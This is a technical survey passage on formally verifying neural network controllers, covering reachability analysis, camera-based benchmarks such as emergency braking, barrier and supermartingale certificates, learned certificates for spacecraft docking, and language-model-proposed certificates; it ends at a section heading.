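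Backward analysis starts from the unsafe set and looks for the states that lead to it. With disturbances such as wind, the same state can lead to different trajectories, so *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes states that may reach a set from states that must reach it. To prove safety, the verifier over-approximates the states that may reach the unsafe set and checks that no starting state is among them. To prove that the system reaches a goal, it under-approximates the states that must reach the goal and checks that they include every starting state. Both calculations are difficult because many different inputs can produce the same action, so the network cannot simply be run in reverse.

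Forward and backward analysis can be combined. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) divides the horizon into $F$ forward steps and $B$ backward steps. If the forward set after $F$ steps does not overlap the set of states that may become unsafe $B$ steps later, no trajectory is unsafe at step $F+B$. The check has to cover every step at which a violation could occur. If overestimation widened each set by 1% per step, both would be 3.3 times too wide after 119 steps, whereas a single set would be 10.7 times too wide after 238. The actual gain varies because one direction may overestimate much more than the other.

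### What current tools prove when the state is known

The annual ARCH-COMP competition compares tools on systems in which a network controls a physical process and receives its state directly. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 results for four tools and 12 benchmarks. The controllers are small, with at most about 1,000 units, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The set of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025.

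| System | State variables | Tools that proved the property |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | all four, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | CORA in 33 s, CROWN-Reach in 3,466 s |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | CROWN-Reach in 135 s, CORA in 412 s |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | all four, in 2.3 to 33 s |
| CartPole | 4 | CORA in 227 s, for a smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | none for the full starting set |

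These results depend on more than the number of state variables. CORA, a reachability tool from the Technical University of Munich, handled the quadrotor in half a minute but proved the CartPole property only after the starting range of each variable was shrunk to 40% of its original width, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume. The CartPole controller acts every 0.02 seconds and the property concerns the interval from 8 to 10 seconds, so errors can accumulate over up to 500 decisions. In the docking problem, a policy trained by reinforcement learning must keep the spacecraft below a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the problem's difficulty to this nonlinear limit. Simulated runs look stable, but CORA's reachable set grows uncontrollably. JuliaReach, another of the four tools, succeeds when the range of starting velocities is halved.

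How a controller is trained also affects how long it takes to verify. The two navigation controllers have the same architecture and task, but the robust one was trained on sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified the robust controller about 180 times as fast as the standard one.

Results also depend on easily overlooked details of the model, such as how it treats time. Three tools proved that a neural network controller keeps a pendulum within its limits when the network reacts every 0.05 seconds. A fourth, immrax, found a violation because it assumes that the same network reacts continuously. The property also fails for this network in the version that Akinwande and colleagues tested, in which the pendulum itself moves in discrete steps.

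Their comparison uses discrete-time versions of the 2025 benchmarks, in which eight of the 12 properties are true. CLIPPER proved six of these and CORA five, and no tool proved the quadrotor or docking properties. CLIPPER was between 3.5 and 1,000 times as fast as two earlier tools that encode the problem as a mixed-integer program. CORA was faster than CLIPPER on the steered-vehicle and navigation benchmarks, probably because the set of states rotates as the vehicle turns. CORA uses shapes that can tilt, while CLIPPER encloses each set in a box aligned with the coordinate axes. If the set is a square turned by 45 degrees, the box must be 1.41 times as wide as the square's side.

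### Replacing the camera with a renderer

When the policy receives camera images, forward analysis fails at its first step, because no formula gives the set of images that could arise from a set of states. Allowing every pixel to vary by a fixed amount does not help much. As Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) point out in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, a slight change in camera angle can alter every pixel, so the allowed variation would have to be so large that the bounds would be uninformative.

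*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) replaces the camera with the image generator from a generative adversarial network, which is trained to produce images that a second network mistakes for real ones. The generator takes the state and a few extra numbers, called latent variables, that account for differences between images of the same state. The generator and policy together form a single network with few inputs, so the methods for known states apply again. A verifier can then check a requirement for all images this generator can produce of a car five metres ahead, which replaces the vague requirement "for all images of a car five metres ahead".

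In that work's test problem, an aircraft taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline. Its state is its distance from the centreline and its heading error. The camera image is reduced to 128 grey pixels (8 by 16). A network estimates the state from the image, and the controller adjusts the steering once per second in proportion to both estimates.

Cai, Fan and Bak used this problem to measure how much the analysis improves when it keeps the link between state and action and when it unrolls steps. They first added the dynamics as an extra layer for α,β-CROWN, but this failed because the initial bounds on the steering angle extended past 90 degrees, where the tangent in the equations becomes infinite. They then switched to an exact method for ReLU networks. From anywhere within 10 metres and 10 degrees of the centreline, the reachable set shrinks until it stops changing,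 and the bound then covers all later steps. The set settled at 661 grid cells with the original method, 383 when the analysis kept the link within each step, and 240 when it also unrolled two steps. Unrolling raised the computing time from 51 to 3,955 hours. For a controller with less training, both improved methods could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway, which the original method could not do.

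### GANs, world models and geometry

The renderer determines which images a proof covers. In the GAN for the braking car, four latent variables range from −0.01 to 0.01. These values do not correspond to any particular weather or lighting, so an engineer cannot tell which real conditions the proof covers.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, remove the latent variables, so their world model renders exactly one image per state. Its training emphasizes the pixels that affect the policy's action and penalizes any difference between the actions on real and rendered images. They compared it with a GAN on a simulated braking car and three standard control tasks. On all four, the world model's images and the resulting actions were closer to the originals, and its bounds on the margin by which a property holds were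 1.9 to 69 times narrower. The bounds are narrower partly because the problem is easier, since one image per state cannot represent changes in sunlight. Training on the policy's actions also risks fitting the model to that policy rather than to the camera. When the penalty was very strong, the image error was 2.8 to 10.8 times as large as without it, yet the trajectories still matched well.

In the stochastic world model of Akinwande and colleagues, the only latent variable is the sun's altitude, so its range corresponds to a definite set of lighting conditions. The altitude rescales and shifts the image's brightness and the model's last internal layer, while the distance and speed determine the geometry of the scene. The training images came from simulated drives by the benchmark's policy, but the team fitted the model only to the images, not to the policy's actions. The model has 28,591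 parameters and trains in about 30 seconds.

This model scored 0.823 for structural similarity on colour frames from other drives, where 1 means identical, against 0.489 for a GAN with 3.86 million parameters. The comparison may favour the world model. Its training frames came from the same collection as the test frames, and it received the correct sun altitude for each one. The GAN's training data is unpublished, and its latent variables were fixed at the middle of their range.

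Estornell and colleagues bound the camera image without a learned renderer. They divide the scene into objects, such as a cart and a pole, and describe how each one moves in the image when the state changes. For a range of pole angles, this gives lower and upper bounds on every pixel, and layering the objects then bounds the complete image. They tested the method on CartPole, a pendulum and a two-link arm, with colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. At that size, bounding the image took 4 to 26 seconds per step, and the reachable sets remained useful for several steps. The bounds avoid the error of a learned renderer, but the method only works if the scene separates into objects whose motion in the image has a known formula, which is much harder to achieve for a street than for a cart and a pole.

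### The emergency-braking benchmark

The braking car is the most thoroughly analysed problem of this kind. Its policy acts 20 times per second on 32-by-32-pixel images. A grid divides the two-dimensional set of starting states into 10,000 cells. To certify a cell, a verifier must show that the car stops in time from every state in it, for every sequence of images the renderer can produce.

Cai, Fan and Bak used a GAN that renders grey images, and found a crash in 3,463 cells by simulation. Unrolling two steps proved 384 cells safe. Unrolling three proved 2,669 safe and left 3,868 unresolved, and longer unrolling took too much time. They then had the policy make decisions less often. At 10 decisions per second, 7.4% of cells remained unresolved and the number of cells with a crash rose by 1.7%. At five per second, 3.5% remained unresolved and the number with a crash rose by 4.4%. The slower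 policy brakes slightly worse but is easier to verify, because the car moves further between decisions and the analysis rounds its position less often.

In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues resolved every cell at the original 20 decisions per second. Their procedure first runs 5,000 random simulations per cell to look for a crash. If it finds none, it tries forward analysis with splitting, then symbolic analysis, and finally backward analysis from the unsafe set. They also applied it to colour images rendered by their world model.

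| Cells | Grey images, Cai, Fan and Bak | Grey images, Akinwande and colleagues | Colour images, Akinwande and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved safe | 2,669 | 6,536 | 4,677 |
| Crash found | 3,463 | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Unresolved | 3,868 | 0 | 1,825 |

Most of the crashes would happen under any policy. Stopping from speed $v$ under full braking takes about $v^2/15.9$ metres, so no policy could stop in time from roughly 32% of the grid's area. The procedure also counts a cell as unsafe if a single run from it fails, so some cells counted as unsafe contain safe states.

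For grey images, backward analysis proved 3,774 cells safe, plain forward analysis 2,208, forward analysis with tuned bounds and splitting 551, and symbolic analysis three. The low count for symbolic analysis is surprising because unrolling produced the earlier results, and the researchers do not yet know why it is so low. Symbolic analysis received only cells on which forward analysis had failed, but backward analysis ran even later and still proved thousands safe.

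The grey benchmark took 1,043 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, about 160 for the first 80% of the cells and about 880 for the last 20%. Akinwande and colleagues report that the earlier method took 374 GPU-hours, but the appendix by Cai, Fan and Bak gives that figure for a policy that makes 10 decisions per second, so the two totals are not directly comparable.

The colour version originally used a larger GAN and an attention-based network to estimate distance, which together did not fit in an H100's memory. After the world model and a convolutional network replaced them, the procedure resolved over 80% of the cells in 550 GPU-hours, and backward analysis supplied 4,216 of the 4,677 proofs. Of the 1,825 unresolved cells, 1,822 had not yet been tried. If each remaining cell takes as much GPU time as the last ones in the grey version, the whole benchmark will take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

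A separate test measured how attention affects verification time. Within about 10 GPU-hours, the procedure verified 120 cells with the convolutional network, 55 with an attention network of similar size and 10 with the full-size attention network. The full-size network was also the most accurate, with an average distance error of 0.17 metres compared with 0.38 for the other two. A developer who wants a proof within this computing time may therefore have to accept a less accurate distance estimate. However, Cai, Fan and Bak had already proved 5,707 cells safe with an attention network and the larger GAN at 10 decisions per second, using 3,609 hours of computing.

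### Choosing what to split

With more than two state variables, a uniform grid quickly becomes too large, so the verifier has to choose its splits carefully. Geng and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a cell remains unresolved. It may contain both safe and unsafe states, in which case no bound can classify the whole cell. Its states may also be all safe or all unsafe, but with bounds too loose to show it. In their four tasks, the renderer and policy together caused 67% to 78% of the bounds' excess width on average, and the equations of motion caused the rest.

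Their method, action-guided splitting, treats these cases differently. It runs 1,000 simulations and fits a statistical model that predicts where the property changes from true to false. If this boundary appears to cross a cell, the method splits the cell across it. For every other unresolved cell, it takes each state variable in turn, cuts the cell in half along that variable, simulates one run from the centre of each half, and adds up the differences between the two runs' actions. It then splits the cell along the variable with the largest total. The predictions only affect where the method splits cells and which cells it analyses first, so a wrong prediction wastes time but cannot produce a false proof.

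In CartPole, the image shows the cart's position and the pole's angle but not how fast they are changing. An older splitting rule is based only on the current action, so it never splits the range of cart velocities, even though velocity affects all later images. With this rule, 86% of the starting set remained unresolved after 800 seconds. Halving the ranges of all four variables each time left 21.88% unresolved, and action-guided splitting left 8.18%.

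It was less successful with a braking car whose brake strength and rolling resistance were also uncertain. Even with action-guided splitting, 55.55% of the starting set remained unresolved. The starting distances spanned only two metres, and the analysis covered just 20 steps, or two seconds.

### What a proof with a renderer covers

A proof with a learned renderer holds for the surrogate system, in which the renderer replaces the camera. It would also hold for a real car with the same dynamics if the renderer could produce every image the car's camera might capture in each state. This condition is not met exactly even in simulation. On unseen simulated frames, the colour world model's typical pixel error was 12% of the brightness range, even though the model was given the correct sun altitude.

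A difference between two images is harmless if the policy acts the same on both, so Geng and colleagues also compared trajectories with rendered images to trajectories with original ones. Averaged over 20 starting states, the states differed by at most 0.8% of their range on the three standard control tasks and by 4.45% for the braking car. Transferring a proof would require a bound on the worst case rather than an average. Geng and colleagues leave a statistical bound on the deviation to future work. Without a bound, the match between renderer and camera remains an assumption that the certificate has to list with the others.

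## Guarantees without a time limit from barrier functions and supermartingales

Forward analysis proves safety only up to the last step it computes, unless the reachable set stops changing, as it did for the taxiing aircraft. A barrier function can also prove safety without a time limit. It assigns a number to every state, with a threshold between the starting states and the unsafe ones. The proof shows that no single step can carry the number across this threshold, so the system never reaches an unsafe state, and there is no need to compute its trajectories.

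### One check for every step

For the braking car with known distance $d$ and speed $v$, a suitable function is

$$V(d,v) = \frac{v^2}{15.86} + 0.05\,v - d.$$

The first two terms slightly overestimate how far the car travels under full braking (15.86 is twice the maximum deceleration), so the car still has room to stop whenever $V$ is negative. At the obstacle, $d$ is zero or less and $V$ is zero or more. If a verifier proves that the policy's command leads from every state with $V<0$ to another state with $V<0$, then a car that starts with $V<0$ never hits the obstacle, however long the drive lasts.

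Full braking meets this condition because it lowers $V$ by about 0.01 per step. The policy may also brake less when it has room. At 20 m/s and 40 metres, one step of coasting raises $V$ from −13.8 to −13.1, which the condition allows. At the same speed and 26.5 metres, it raises $V$ from −0.3 to 0.4, so a policy that coasts there fails the check.

The check involves only one decision and one application of the equations of motion, so it avoids the long unrolled networks used in trajectory analysis. But someone has to find $V$, and the condition must hold at every state with $V<0$, including states that never occur in a real drive.

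A barrier function proves that something never happens. To prove that something eventually happens, engineers use a function that keeps falling, such as the braking car's speed. The classical version is a Lyapunov function, which is zero at a resting point, positive everywhere else, and falls along every trajectory towards that point.

Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, combine the two ideas in a reach-while-avoid certificate. For some constants $\alpha > \beta$ and $\varepsilon > 0$, it satisfies three conditions:

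- $V(x) \le \beta$ at every starting state;
- $V(x) \ge \alpha$ at every unsafe state;
- $V$ falls by at least $\varepsilon$ in the next step from every state outside the goal with $V(x) \le \beta$.

Along a trajectory, $V$ starts at or below $\beta$ and can only decrease until the trajectory reaches the goal, so it never reaches $\alpha$. Because $V$ is bounded below, it cannot keep falling by $\varepsilon$ forever, so the trajectory must reach the goal.

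### Adding chance

Wind, a wet road or a policy that picks its actions at random can all make the next state uncertain. A single unlucky gust may then raise $V$, so the conditions refer to its average instead:

$$V(x) \ge 0 \text{ everywhere}, \qquad V(x) \ge 1 \text{ if } x \text{ is unsafe}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[V(x') \mid x] \le V(x) \text{ if } x \text{ is safe}.$$

Here $x'$ is the next state, and the average covers the randomness of both the environment and the policy. A quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its current value is called a supermartingale. Together these conditions imply that the probability of ever becoming unsafe is at most $V(x_0)$, where $x_0$ is the starting state.

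The proof takes a few lines. Freeze each run at its first unsafe state, and let $V_n$ be the value after $n$ steps. The average of $V_n$ never exceeds $V(x_0)$, because each step keeps it level or lowers it, and frozen runs do not change. The runs that have become unsafe by step $n$ contribute at least 1 each to this average, and the others contribute at least 0. Therefore

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe by step } n) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[V_n] \;\le\; V(x_0).$$

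The right-hand side does not depend on $n$, so the bound also holds with no time limit. This is Ville's inequality, and *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) bases its account of such certificates on it. *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) scales the function differently. It requires $V$ to be at most 1 at the start and at least $1/(1-p)$ at unsafe states, which proves safety with probability at least $p$.

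A random walk shows how the bound works. The walk starts at 0 and moves up by one with probability 0.4 or down by one with probability 0.6. Position 10 is unsafe. Take $V(x) = 1.5^{\,x-10}$, which equals 1 at position 10. An upward step multiplies $V$ by 1.5 and a downward step divides it by 1.5, so on average a step multiplies it by

$$0.4 \cdot 1.5 + \frac{0.6}{1.5} = 1.$$

All three conditions hold, so the risk from 0 is at most $1.5^{-10} \approx 0.017$. The bound is exact for this walk, but most certificates give a looser one.

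A ranking supermartingale is a function of the system's state whose expected value falls by at least $\varepsilon$ per step until the system reaches its goal. It proves that a random system gets there with probability 1. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that starts 10 units from its target and stops within 1 unit of it. Each step moves the robot 0.01 units forwards, or 0.01 units backwards if it slips, which happens a quarter of the time. The distance to the target is then a ranking supermartingale with $\varepsilon = 0.005$, and the robot needs 1,800 steps on average.

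In the scaling used here, a reach-avoid supermartingale $V$ proves that, with probability at least $1 - V(x_0)$, the system reaches the goal without first becoming unsafe.

### When the assumed dynamics are wrong

Suppose the random walk's true probability of moving up is 0.45. Each step then multiplies $V$ by $0.45 \cdot 1.5 + 0.55/1.5 \approx 1.04$ on average. The certificate is void because its proof, though valid, relies on the premise that $V$ does not rise on average. The true probability of reaching the unsafe position, 10, is $(0.45/0.55)^{10} \approx 0.13$, almost eight times the bound. If the probability of moving up were 0.5, the walk would be certain to reach it eventually.

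An engineer who knows only that the probability is at most 0.45 can use $V(x) = (0.55/0.45)^{x-10}$ instead. Its expected value does not rise for any probability up to 0.45, even one that changes from step to step. This certificate covers more environments, but it gives a weaker bound of 0.13, even if the true probability is 0.4.

*Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates* (Wang, Wu and Singh, 2026) applies the same idea to systems without randomness. It requires $V$ to fall by $\varepsilon$ at every state within a distance $\delta$ of the predicted next state. The ordinary condition, which covers only the predicted state, implies this if $V$ cannot change too steeply. If $V$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance (its Lipschitz constant) and falls by at least $\varepsilon_r$ at the predicted state, it falls by at least $\varepsilon_r - L\delta$ at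 every state within $\delta$ of it. A certificate with $\varepsilon_r = 0.1$ and $L = 5$ therefore tolerates any perturbation smaller than 0.02 per step.

Wang and colleagues tried several ways of training such certificates. Adversarial training searches for the worst nearby state and penalizes a high value there, but the search may miss the worst case, so it proves nothing by itself. Another method penalizes an upper bound on $L$, computed as the product of the layers' largest possible amplifications. On an inverted pendulum and a docking spacecraft, their methods increased the certified perturbation size by up to 4.6 times and the success rate under strong perturbations by up to 2.4 times. A single $\delta$ for the whole state space can be wasteful when the model is less accurate in some regions than in others. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*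 (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) allows the disturbance limit to depend on the state. Either kind of limit has to come from measurements or engineering knowledge.

Giacobbe and colleagues instead test the certificate while the system runs. Their monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each step, bets part of it that $V$ will change by more than the certificate allows. If the certificate is valid, no betting strategy can gain on average, so the wealth is itself a supermartingale. Ville's inequality then applies again, so an alarm raised when the wealth reaches 20 has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, however long the monitor runs.

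For the random walk, a stake of one quarter multiplies the wealth by 1.125 after an upward step and by about 0.917 after a downward one. If the true probability of an upward step is 0.45, the wealth typically takes about 580 steps to reach 20. By then the walk has usually drifted far below its starting point or reached position 10, so the alarm comes too late to help. Monitoring is more useful for systems that run for a long time or repeat the same task. An alarm does not mean the system will fail. If a slope raises the robot's chance of slipping from 25% to 45%, the robot no longer makes the promised progress of 0.005 per step, but it still moves forwards on average and reaches its target.

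### Noise that eventually wins

Some systems have no useful safety guarantee over unlimited time. The random walk can stay safe forever only because it can drift down without limit. With a floor at −10, where a downward step leaves the walk in place, it will eventually take 20 upward steps in a row and reach position 10 with probability 1. The certificate fails at the floor, where a step multiplies $V$ by $0.4 \cdot 1.5 + 0.6 = 1.2$ on average. Cao and colleagues point out that any system that must stay in a bounded region while unbounded Gaussian noise acts on it at every step will also eventually leave that region with probability 1. The only correct bound on its risk is therefore 1.

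A finite horizon avoids this problem. If the expected value of $V$ rises by at most $c$ per step, the probability of becoming unsafe within $N$ steps is at most $V(x_0) + cN$. For the walk with a floor, $c$ is about 0.00006, so the bound is about 0.08 for 1,000 steps and reaches 1 after about 16,000. A system may reach its goal before the noise drives it out of the safe set, so a reach-avoid guarantee can still be informative.

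If the noise is bounded, the policy may be able to keep the system in a set that no disturbance within the bound can push it out of. Once the system safely reaches such a robust invariant set, it stays safe. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) uses these sets to extend a finite-time guarantee to unlimited time when the noise distribution is known only from data.

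When there are few enough states, no certificate is necessary, because a computer can calculate the risk exactly. Let $r_n(x)$ be the risk of reaching position 10 within $n$ steps from $x$. It is 1 at position 10, and for the walk without a floor it satisfies

$$r_n(x) = 0.4\, r_{n-1}(x+1) + 0.6\, r_{n-1}(x-1)$$

everywhere else. From position 0, the risk is about 0.0001 within 10 steps and 0.00036 within 12. Probabilistic model checkers automate such calculations, and for an unlimited horizon they solve for the limit.

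Neural policies are much harder for these tools. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, encoded ReLU policies directly for current model checkers, which solved almost nothing. Their method works on systems with bounded integer variables. It groups states by yes-or-no conditions, such as whether $x + y \le 1$, and calculates the highest possible risk in the smaller system of groups. If that risk is acceptable, the policy is safe.

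If the calculated risk is too high, the cause may be how states were grouped. For example, two dangerous paths with a probability of 3% each may appear to add up to 6%, even though no single starting state allows both. The method then adds a condition that separates the two paths' starting states and repeats the calculation. By trying different risk limits, it produced non-trivial upper and lower bounds on the risk over an unlimited horizon. According to Vinzent and colleagues, earlier work on policies that choose actions at random covered only a finite number of steps.

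### How a network learns a certificate

Few systems are simple enough for someone to guess $V$. Researchers therefore train a second network to represent it, often together with the policy. The usual procedure is a loop between a learner and a verifier:

1. The learner samples states and adjusts the network to reduce violations of the conditions at those states.
2. When the samples show no more violations, the verifier searches the whole state space for one.
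3. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the learner adds it and some nearby states to the training data and continues.
4. If the verifier proves that there is no violation, the certificate is valid.

Only the verifier has to be sound, so the learner can use any heuristic.

The loop may never end, because fixing one counterexample can create another elsewhere. If it runs out of time, the failure does not show whether the policy is unsafe, the certificate network is too small or the search was unlucky. Verifying the certificate is also harder than checking the policy alone, because the condition compares $V$ at two successive states and so contains the policy, the equations of motion and two copies of the certificate network.

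Randomness adds another difficulty, because no general formula gives the expected value of a network's output. Chatterjee and colleagues place a grid over the state space and bound the expected value at each grid point with interval arithmetic. They require the condition to hold at each point with a small margin, which covers the states in between. For example, if every state is within 0.01 of a grid point and the difference between the two sides of the condition changes by at most 5 per unit of distance, a margin of 0.05 is enough. As in reachability analysis, the grid quickly becomes too large as the number of variables grows.

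In *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025) split only the cells where the check fails. Their certificates cover continuous time, which a model with discrete steps may represent inaccurately. In one example, the average state falls to 50% of its initial value after one unit of time in the discrete model, but only to 61% in the continuous one. They demonstrated the method on problems including an inverted pendulum with random disturbances and a neural controller.

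Several papers from 2026 change the loop of training and verification. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) trains on whole sets of states instead of sampled points. Its training error is an upper bound on every violation, so an error of zero is already a proof that the certificate is valid. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition that holds exactly when a ReLU barrier certificate is valid, so the verifier can also prove that a candidate is invalid.

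Certificates with simpler shapes can handle more state variables. In *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026) train controllers together with a flat-sided region that the system cannot leave, using an approach that scales to more than 50 state variables. Such a region is much less flexible than a neural certificate, so this result does not mean that neural certificates work with that many variables.

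### Docking a spacecraft in stages

Mandal and colleagues tested the loop on a version of the docking problem that no tool in the 2026 reachability competition solved for the full set of starting states. A 12-kilogram spacecraft has to reach a square with sides of 0.7 metres around another spacecraft. The approaching spacecraft has four state variables for its position and velocity in a plane, and its thrusters can push with up to 1 newton in each direction. The speed limit rises from 0.2 m/s at the target to about 0.22 m/s at 10 metres away.

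In 4,000 test runs for each of several policies, a policy's size was a poor predictor of its safety. Three policies docked in every run, but the one with two layers of 32 units stayed within the speed limit in only 5% of runs, compared with 100% for two layers of 64 units and 92% for two layers of 200 units.

For the proofs, the researchers chose the smallest networks for which the loop finished in a reasonable time. The policy had two layers of 20 units each (562 parameters), and the certificate had two layers of 30 units each (1,111 parameters). They used Marabou as the verifier and limited each run of the loop to 12 hours. All times below include training and checking.

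With ordinary reach-while-avoid certificates, the loop succeeded in only one of 25 trials, five for each of five starting regions. That success was for starting positions within 1 metre of the target along each axis. Mandal and colleagues then used a method they call filtering, which fixes the value of $V$ in advance at −10 in the goal and 1.2 in the unsafe region, so the network only had to learn its values for the remaining states. Filtering makes the condition on unsafe states true by construction and removes one of the verifier's queries. With it, all five trials for starting positions within 2 metres succeeded, in two hours on average. The loop also succeeded for 3 metres, but it failed in every trial for 4 and 5 metres.

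Composition extended the range further. The first policy and certificate were trained for a small region around the target. Another pair was then trained for a larger region, with the goal of reaching any state from which the existing certificate already guaranteed success. As the spacecraft moves inwards, a simple controller switches from each policy to the next inside the region that the next certificate covers, so the separate proofs combine into one proof for the whole approach. Five stages covered starting positions within 11 metres along each axis, and the loop produced them in a little over nine hours.

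This proof covers five small policies that were trained to be provable, not one that a developer already had. The original benchmark starts the spacecraft up to 150 metres away. The certificates also have a very small margin, requiring $V$ to fall by only $10^{-7}$ per step. A fall of 1 could therefore take ten million steps, although policies of similar size docked in 50 to 60 steps on average in tests. With this margin and a Lipschitz constant of 1, Wang and colleagues' formula guarantees safety only for perturbations below $10^{-7}$, or a tenth of a micrometre in position. $V$ may fall faster at most states, but the certificate does not prove it. The small margin also leaves little room for rounding errors in the verifier.

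A companion study, *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024), used another method, $k$-induction, to prove that the spacecraft arrives. It starts from an arbitrary state and checks $k$ successive steps at once. The team made the policy easier to verify by reducing its layers from 256 units to 20, replacing smooth activation functions with ReLUs, and rewarding progress measured by a distance that is linear in the absolute value of each coordinate. Several methods based on reachable sets failed on the same benchmark.

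### Goals that recur forever

A delivery robot may have to keep returning to its charger and never enter a stairwell. This requirement applies to the whole infinite run, so reaching the charger once does not fulfil it. It belongs to the class of ω-regular properties, which includes every property that linear temporal logic can express.

A verifier translates the requirement into an automaton, a small machine that records progress, such as whether the robot has already collected its parcel. The certificate is a function of both the robot's state and the automaton's state. The requirement becomes one or more pairs of sets $(A, B)$. For each pair, if the system visits $A$ infinitely often, it must also visit $B$ infinitely often. For the charger requirement, $A$ contains all states and $B$ contains the states at the charger.

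A Streett supermartingale proves this condition for one pair. It is a function $W \ge 0$ on a set of states that the system never leaves. The expected value of $W$ falls by at least $\varepsilon$ after a state in $A$ outside $B$, does not rise after a state outside both sets, and may rise by any amount after a state in $B$. Because $W$ cannot become negative, the expected number of visits to $A$ between one visit to $B$ and the next is finite. With probability 1, the system therefore visits $B$ infinitely often or $A$ only finitely often.

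*Verifying Omega-Regular Properties of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Proof Certificates* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses functions of two states instead of one and covers neural controllers with and without noise. A property can hold even when no certificate for it exists, but for systems with countably many states, *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) develops certificates that exist whenever the property holds.

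Reinforcement learning may already compute much of what such a proof needs. Many training methods estimate a value function $J$, the expected total of discounted future rewards from each state. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) shows that with the right reward, this function can be turned into a certificate.

For the charger, the reward is 1 at the charger and 0 elsewhere. Away from the charger, the value is $J(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[J(s')]$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. The expected next value is therefore higher than the current one:

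$$\mathbb{E}[J(s')] - J(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[J(s')] > 0.$$

Since $J$ is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, $W = 1/(1-\gamma) - J$ is never negative, and it falls on average until the robot reaches the charger. For a general pair of sets, the policy also earns the reward once it can never visit $A$ or $B$ again. A second version of the theorem needs only the specification. Its reward is positive for visits to $B$ and negative for visits to $A$ outside $B$, and the discount applies only at those states.

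The theorem assumes that the policy fulfils the requirement with probability 1 and that the expected time to the next reward is at most $H$. A developer does not know in advance whether these assumptions hold, but can compute $W$ and check its conditions. If the conditions hold, they prove that the policy fulfils the requirement.

Abate and colleagues tested this on a slippery maze of 20 by 20 cells with eight requirements, whose automata had two to seven states. For each requirement, they compared a policy that fulfils it with one that does not. All certificates for the good policies passed, and all those for the bad ones failed. The model checker PRISM confirmed that the good policies fulfil their requirements with probability 1 and found probabilities between 0.02 and 0.83 for the others.

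The largest combined system in the experiment had at most 2,800 states, so the value functions could be calculated exactly, without a neural network. A learned value function would be harder to use because the guaranteed decrease in $W$ is only $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{H-1}$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is 0.0037 if the next reward is at most 100 steps away on average, but about 0.0000004 for 1,000 steps. A small error in the learned values could then exceed this decrease and make the check fail even for a good policy.

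### Certificates that a language model proposes

A language model can also replace the learner and write a certificate as a formula. In *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), the model proposes a Lyapunov or barrier function and, if the system needs one, a policy. LLM2Cert derives the conditions the proposal must satisfy, tests them on sampled states, and then sends each one to SMT solvers or to Lean, a proof assistant in which a small trusted program checks every step. If a solver finds a counterexample, the language model revises its proposal. If the solvers cannot decide a condition, a language model tries to write a Lean proof and uses the error messages to repair it.

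In one example with two state variables, the system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The language model proposed the barrier function $1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2$, which is zero on the unit circle, and a policy that pushes the state towards the origin. SMT solvers proved three of the four conditions. The fourth, that the state moves inwards everywhere on the circle, contains a cosine, and the only suitable solver timed out after 30 seconds. The third attempt at a Lean proof succeeded.

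LLM2Cert certified 81 of 105 systems, 25 of which have five or more state variables. On the 51 systems that at least one of five earlier tools could handle, it certified 40, and those tools together certified 19. Their total falls to 11 when the conditions must hold exactly, because some of the tools allow a small numerical error or leave out the states closest to the equilibrium.

The solvers settled 253 of the 296 conditions for the 81 certificates, and Lean settled the other 43. Checking took 2.5 seconds on average for polynomial systems and about four minutes for non-polynomial ones. Lean alone took eight to eleven minutes on the systems it could verify and failed on 17 of the 81 certificates. A separate checker has confirmed the 43 Lean proofs, but the other 253 results depend on the solvers being correct.

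In these examples, the policy is a one-line formula, such as $u_0 = -x_1/(1+x_1^2)$. LLM2Cert designs such a policy together with its proof. But a developer with a trained network needs a certificate for that network, and every condition that involves the next state would include the network's hundreds of ReLUs.

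## Certificates stated in a learned latent space

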